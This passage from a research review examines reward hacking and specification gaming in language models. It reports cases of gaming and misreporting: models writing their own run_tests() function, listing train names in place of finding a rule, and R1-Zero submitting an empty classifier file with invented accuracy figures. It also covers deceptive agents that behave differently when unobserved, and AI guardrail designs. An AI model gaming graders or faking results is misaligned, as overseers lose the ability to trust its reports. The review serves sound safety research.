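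Pretraining on aligned text did not prevent later fine-tuning from making models misaligned. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, and all four became misaligned each time, including the model that had chosen the safe answer most often.

### What a trained predictor might be

Several kinds of system could produce the behaviour seen in these experiments. One view treats a language model as a simulator that can produce characters with many different goals, none of which is the simulator's own. Hubinger and colleagues broadly agree with the writer Janus that how well a model predicts does not determine which goals the characters it predicts have. They prefer to call the model a predictor of the world, because what a person writes depends on their surroundings and on other people, and a model that represented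 only one author at a time would miss much of this.

Training text can be compared to the view from a camera. The model learns to predict what the camera will show, and a prompt establishes only that certain words appeared. Given the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts what usually follows those words, whether or not a trustworthy assistant wrote it.

Hubinger and colleagues list other things a trained model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent pursuing a proxy goal such as producing grammatical sentences, and a deceptive agent seeking power. Different evidence would be relevant to each possibility.

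| What the model might be | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| A collection of heuristics | Its characters stop making sense in unfamiliar situations |
| A predictor of characters and their world | Goals change with the character, and none stays constant |
| An agent that minimises its current loss | It interferes with the measurement of its loss when it can, whichever character it is writing |
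| An agent that maximises long-run accuracy | It favours words that lead to easily predicted text, whichever character it is writing |
| A deceptive agent seeking power | It predicts well in training but acts differently when it expects no correction |

Most of the evidence fits the view that the model is a predictor of characters. GPT-5.2's answers reversed when the character in the prompt changed, and Vetter and colleagues could increase or reduce misconduct by changing features that represent kinds of character. None of these experiments tested for a preference for predictable text that persists across characters. Evidence that models plan ahead when they write does not settle whether they have such a preference, because human authors plan too.

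Such a test would work best on a model trained only to predict text, because later training often makes a chatbot's writing more predictable for other reasons, and this could be mistaken for a goal of long-run accuracy. No test of behaviour could rule out the deceptive agent, since it would behave like a good predictor whenever it suspected a test. Researchers would need to find the goal in the model's internals, or show that training is unlikely to produce one.

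A model with no goals can still be dangerous if someone lets it act. Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictor would not try to turn the world into a computer for making better predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. They would not trust even a human doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence.

### Predictors built not to act

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose to avoid imitation altogether. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argues that a system that imitates people could combine the human instinct for self-preservation with abilities no human has, and could run many copies of itself. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world without acting in it. It would generate theories that account for its data and use them to give the probability that a statement is true. It could serve as a guardrail that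 estimates the harm from another AI's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

The latest version, from Bengio and colleagues in 2026, is a predictor trained on a dataset that labels most text as claims somebody made. To explain why a website claimed that a drug is safe, the model must account for several possible causes, including that the drug is safe. Users can then ask for the probability that the drug is safe instead of the words a person would probably write next. In the same way, the model would treat a story about an AI that fears shutdown as evidence about what people write, rather than imitate the AI in the story.

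Outside science and mathematics, most text consists of claims, so the model is rarely trained on facts stated directly. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will still learn to estimate the facts, because one fact can explain many claims. They treat this assumption as one that needs testing.

Their main theorem concerns predictors that would make some specified harm too likely even with the guardrail in place. It limits the probability that training produces one:

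$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\,R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with about the same loss, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. If $C$ were a billion, the upper bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take coordinated errors, and $C$ to be small because training never rewards the effects of an answer. But emergent misalignment suggests how $C$ could be large. Vetter and colleagues changed a model's answers to many different questions by changing a single feature, so errors that look like a rare coincidence may have a single cause. That feature may have come from imitating characters, which the new dataset is meant to prevent, but experiments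 on a trained system are needed to test whether it would.

The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden goal could in principle survive in parts of the network that the network cannot express in words. The 2026 paper sets out the conditions the dataset must meet but gives no finished method for producing it. Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described that work as still under way in November 2026.

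### Accurate prediction or an exploited proxy

A base model that writes a convincing villain is doing what it was trained to do. If someone then uses the villain's words as advice, or connects them to tools that carry out commands, they are using an accurate prediction for a purpose that the training did not specify. This is not specification gaming, because the output that scores well in training is also the output the training was intended to produce.

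The case changes if a developer trains on web text hoping to get a well-behaved assistant. A model that predicts AIs will behave as they do in its training text then has a lower loss but does not behave as the developer wanted, like the code model that reproduces programmers' bugs. The experiments by Tice and colleagues come close to the ideal check because they changed the text and kept the model's design the same. The behaviour changed with the text, so this version counts as specification gaming if we treat the dataset as part of the specification. It is a mild form because developers normally expect to shape the assistant in later training.

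Predicting how a new AI will behave differs from copying bugs, because a programmer's next line exists before the model predicts it, while the AI's behaviour is not settled until someone trains and uses it. If the model predicts that AIs deceive people and then writes the AI's part, its prediction helps bring about the deception. Unlike the forecaster in the bank-run example, the model doesn't score better as a result, because nobody compares what it writes in use with an outcome.

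Emergent misalignment fits the definition of specification gaming less well. The models were trained to write insecure code, but the training examples contained no threats or talk of world domination, and the models could learn nearly all of the coding skill without them. As far as these experiments can show, training did not select the wider misconduct because it improved the score, so the misconduct is closer to goal misgeneralisation.

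## What reinforcement learning adds

In most supervised failures, the exploit was already in the data. The photographs of cows contained grass, the insurance records contained costs, and o4-mini's solutions contained a few rewritten tests. The best argument for treating specification gaming as a problem of reinforcement learning is that a reinforcement learner can find exploits that are absent from its data. It can also make a rare exploit common and earn reward by changing the program that grades it.

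### Finding exploits that nobody demonstrated

Supervised training pushes a model towards the particular answer in the data. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) uses a card game in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. With 5, 4, 10 and 7, one solution is $(7-5)\times10+4$. If the training example gives that formula, cross-entropy penalises a model for writing the equally correct $4+10\times(7-5)$. Reinforcement learning rewards both formulas if the reward comes from a program that checks the arithmetic.

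A checker also rewards wrong answers that happen to pass, including ones its author never thought of. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) argues that reinforcement learning helps when checking an answer is easier than producing one, because it only has to search among models that score best on a relatively simple checker. If the checker is simple because it leaves something out, the same search can lead to models that exploit the omission.

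The model still has to produce the exploit once before training can reward it. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so the chance that the exploit appears depends on how many answers the model writes. A run of 200 steps with 256 answers each produces 51,200 answers. An exploit that initially has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each answer has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in that run, and one that starts at one in a million has a 5% chance.

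These odds can improve during training. Suppose an exploit takes two unusual moves, each with a 1% chance, so that both occur together once in 10,000 answers. If the first move earns some reward by itself, reinforcement learning makes it common, and the full exploit then occurs about once in 100 answers. Training on a fixed dataset cannot build up behaviour in this way if it was practically absent from the starting model.

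Reinforcement learning does not always lead to hacking, though. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. EleutherAI also found it harder than expected to get Qwen3 models to hack this way. Trial and error can also lead to gaming without any further training. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and two smaller models gamed tasks after repeatedly reflecting on their earlier attempts within the prompt.

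### Making rare behaviour common

If a behaviour appears in 0.16% of the training data, a model that copies the data perfectly will produce it 0.16% of the time. Reinforcement learning does not hold the behaviour at that rate. Each update tends to make it more likely, as long as it receives more reward than the alternatives.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured this by asking a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, for stories about an ancient forest and rewarding it for using a particular word that the prompt did not mention. Each row of the table is a separate experiment.

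| Rewarded word | Stories containing it at the start | Training steps until half did |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

With a batch size of 128, "Tuesday" would at first have appeared about once every five batches. By step 100 it was in 47.7% of stories and still rising. The researchers planted the reward, so the result is good evidence about amplification but weak evidence about how easily a model finds a flaw in a real grader.

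A model also learns an exploit more slowly when it can earn reward by improving at the intended task. In other runs, the model had to follow writing rules, such as using no commas, while also receiving a hidden reward for using the word "silver". When it got credit for the rules only by passing all of them, which it almost never did, "silver" took 38 steps to appear in half of its answers. When the model could steadily improve its average score on seven rules, it took 77 steps.

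### Changing the grader

The grader in reinforcement learning, unlike an ordinary supervised loss, often runs the model's output as a program, so the output may be able to change its own grade.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with this kind of loophole. They told the models that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but did not show them the function. If a model writes its own `run_tests()`, the environment runs that one too. An answer earns 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the model's own, so a wrong solution that compiles gets full marks if the model's test checks nothing.

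### Listing trains instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, April 2026) compared models trained with verifiable rewards, which a program calculates by checking the answer, with models trained without them. Each model was given 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. A puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels each train as going east or west. The model has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

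A simple checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the correct directions. A model can pass without finding any rule if it writes "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" and so on. Some less obvious answers had the form of a rule but named particular cars.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues gave every train and car a new name, kept their colours and other properties the same, and checked the answer again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the one with new names.

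The table shows each model's number of shortcuts and the share of the 250 hardest puzzles it solved with a real rule. OpenAI does not publish full details of its training, so the entries for its models are assumptions.

| Model | Trained with verifiable rewards | Hardest puzzles solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumably | 44% | 83 |
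| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | Presumably not | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumably not | 1% | 0 |

None of the eight models in the group without verifiable rewards took shortcuts, including five not shown here. GPT-5 nano listed the answers for 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles.

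This pattern fits the idea that verifiable rewards teach models to exploit checkers, but the comparison does not isolate the training method, because the models also differ in size, data and developer. The Ministral models had also had reinforcement learning, with scores from a judge, so the comparison does not test reinforcement learning against purely supervised training. Verifiable rewards alone were also not enough to produce shortcuts. OLMo-3 took none at either size tested, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13.

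Reasoning effort also matters. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low effort and 83 at high effort. GPT-4o wrote only 0.3 million tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.2 million for GPT-5 nano, which may have given it fewer chances to come up with a list. Length can't be the full explanation, because OLMo-3 32B wrote 16 million tokens without taking a shortcut.

Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model with reinforcement learning, one with the simple checker and one with the renaming checker. The scores that the two checkers gave the first model separated after about 250 steps, and the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 after 500 steps. For the model trained with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

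This is strong evidence that the flawed checker caused the shortcuts, since nothing else differed. It also meets the condition in the three-part test that training selected the behaviour because of its score. But both copies were trained with reinforcement learning, so the researchers would have needed a third copy, fine-tuned on examples of correct rules, to find out what reinforcement learning itself contributed.

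### Two models with the same base

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) makes a closer comparison between two models built on the same base, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman describes V3's later training as focused on supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Both worked as agents on tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs, and could edit the tests or read files they were not meant to use.

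V3 exploited the environment in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The 95% confidence intervals (0.1–2.6% and 10.0–18.5%) do not overlap, and the gap was similar in all four kinds of task. V3 mostly read answers left in nearby files, while R1-Zero mostly skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a classifier. It read the checking program, found that the program never opened the classifier's file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

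Thaman cautions that reinforcement learning was not the only difference between the two models' training. R1-Zero skipped the supervised fine-tuning that V3 had, which could explain some of the gap if it made V3 better behaved. Testing the base model would have helped to separate the two effects. Reinforcement learning does not by itself determine how often a model hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training also included it, exploited none of the standard tasks and 1.2% and 1.8% of harder versions, respectively.

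### Filtered fine-tuning is reinforcement learning

The distinction between supervised learning and reinforcement learning weakens when developers have a model write many answers, keep those that pass a test, and fine-tune the model on them. Each round is supervised, because the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of texts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the procedure is also reinforcement learning.

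Take one question, and let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$. The reward $R(y)$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The probability of passing, which is also the expected reward, is

$$p_\theta=\sum_y R(y)\,\pi_\theta(y).$$

The gradient shows how to change $\theta$ to raise this probability fastest. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$,

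$$\nabla p_\theta=\sum_y R(y)\,\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y)=p_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y)\,\big|\,R(y)=1\bigr].$$

The left side is the gradient that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, follows on average. The expectation on the right is the log-likelihood gradient that supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers follows. The two differ only by the factor $p_\theta$, the acceptance rate. One small update on the model's own filtered answers therefore moves the model in the same direction as one step of reinforcement learning.

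Dividing by $p_\theta$ gives the gradient of $\ln p_\theta$, so filtering maximises the logarithm of the pass probability. This has the same best solution as maximising the probability when there is only one question, but with several it changes how much each question counts. If every question contributes the same number of accepted answers, a question with a 1% pass rate gets 100 times the weight it would get under REINFORCE. This could favour hacks, because they may be the few answers that pass on the hardest questions.

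The match is exact only while the answers come from the current model, and after many updates on the same set they no longer do. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning on filtered data can still be understood as maximising a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as established methods that generate answers, filter them and fine-tune on those that remain.

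### How filtering multiplies hacks

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are hacks, which always pass the test, and the other 99% are honest attempts, of which 20% pass. Out of 100 answers, the filter accepts 1 hack and 19.8 honest solutions. The share of hacks in the accepted set is

$$\frac{1}{1+19.8}=4.8\%.$$

If the fine-tuned model matches that set and the pass rates stay the same, the next round accepts 4.8 hacks and 19.0 honest solutions out of every 100 answers, so hacks rise to 20% of the accepted answers. Each round multiplies the odds of a hack by the ratio of the two pass rates, $1/0.2=5$. The share reaches 56% after a third round and 86% after a fourth, even though nobody added an example of cheating at any point.

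The assumption about pass rates matters because training on correct solutions should also improve honest attempts. If half of them passed in the second round instead of a fifth, the share of hacks would rise only to 9%. If all of them passed, filtering would not raise the share of hacks. This explains why Khalifa and colleagues' filter barely changed the share of hacks among o4-mini's solutions, about 97% of which passed.

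The trial and error in this procedure happens when the model writes several answers and the filter keeps some of them, much as population-based training copies the learners that scored best. Whether a "supervised" model could have been rewarded for an exploit therefore depends on where its examples came from and how they were selected.

### Filtering, fine-tuning and prompting in GPT-3.5

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) tried repeated filtering, ordinary fine-tuning and examples in the prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They built eight sets of multiple-choice questions where a bad answer earned a high score. Four sets were for training, and included questions where the model could score well by agreeing with a user's false belief. The other four tested whether hacking spread to new situations. In one of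 these, the model chose between a good program that failed a faulty test and a useless program written to pass it.

For repeated filtering, the model gave five answers to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. They did this for 15 rounds of 400 questions each. Afterwards, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on the four unfamiliar sets. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on a task about sorting email to 19 points on the choice between programs. The model also wrote more often in its reasoning about how its answer would be evaluated.

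In the supervised version, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on high-scoring answers that GPT-4 had written under instructions to seek approval. In the prompting version, they put 20 such answers in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. They measured hacking on question sets missing from the examples and compared it with two baselines, the original model and a model given honest answers. Depending on the setting, hacking was 1.3 to 2.0 times as common as in the higher baseline. Prompting produced little transfer to the four test sets.

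These results show that all three methods can spread hacking to unfamiliar tasks, but they do not show that filtering is worse than fine-tuning. The filtering runs used only questions where a bad answer was rewarded, while about half the examples in the other runs were questions where honesty was rewarded. The baselines and the mix of test questions also differed.

The experiment provides little evidence about how models discover exploits, because every exploit was an option in a multiple-choice question. The model only had to pick it, and sometimes did so before any training.

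### How much is already in the starting model

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, a developer should be able to predict hacking by sampling the model before training. In the word experiments, the rate of hacking before training roughly predicted how quickly hacking increased during training. Above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling reduced the training needed by three to five steps.

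Deng and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on programming tasks in 325 runs and found that a higher starting rate of hacking did not always lead to an earlier onset, which they defined as the first step at which at least half the answers were hacks. With the same starting model, onset changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. It also varied between repeated runs with the same settings.

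Their simulator, SimHack, begins with the starting model's rates of correct answers, hacks and other answers on each problem, which the researchers estimated from up to 1,024 samples per problem. It then imitates training by drawing answers at these rates and adjusting the rates according to which answers earned reward. Success or hacking on one problem can also change the rates on others. The researchers learned the size of these adjustments from ten runs of the smaller model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

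SimHack predicted the median onset of hacking for eight training recipes of the 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%, and its ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Predictions based on five real runs of each recipe did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because hacking never took over before the runs ended. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

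The success of these predictions suggests that, for a known loophole, much of what happens follows from the starting model's behaviour on each problem and the details of the training recipe. The order of the problems, for example, has a large effect. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings of the same problems that delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. Hacking began sooner when training started with easy problems than with many of the alternatives, perhaps because the hard problems, where few honest answers pass, came last.

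A tendency in the starting model may not have come from supervised training. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, note that most major model families have used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards since DeepSeek-R1, and that this earlier training could affect or hide the hacking that later experiments try to measure. They therefore used two models from late 2024, before the practice became standard. Llama-3.2-1B, the model in the word experiments, belongs to the same generation, so such training is unlikely to explain why it adopted "copper" and "midnight" so quickly.

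SimHack also depends on knowing which exploits to look for. The researchers built the loopholes themselves and wrote programs to detect when a model used them. A developer can't estimate the starting rate of an exploit nobody has thought of, but a model may still discover it during reinforcement learning.
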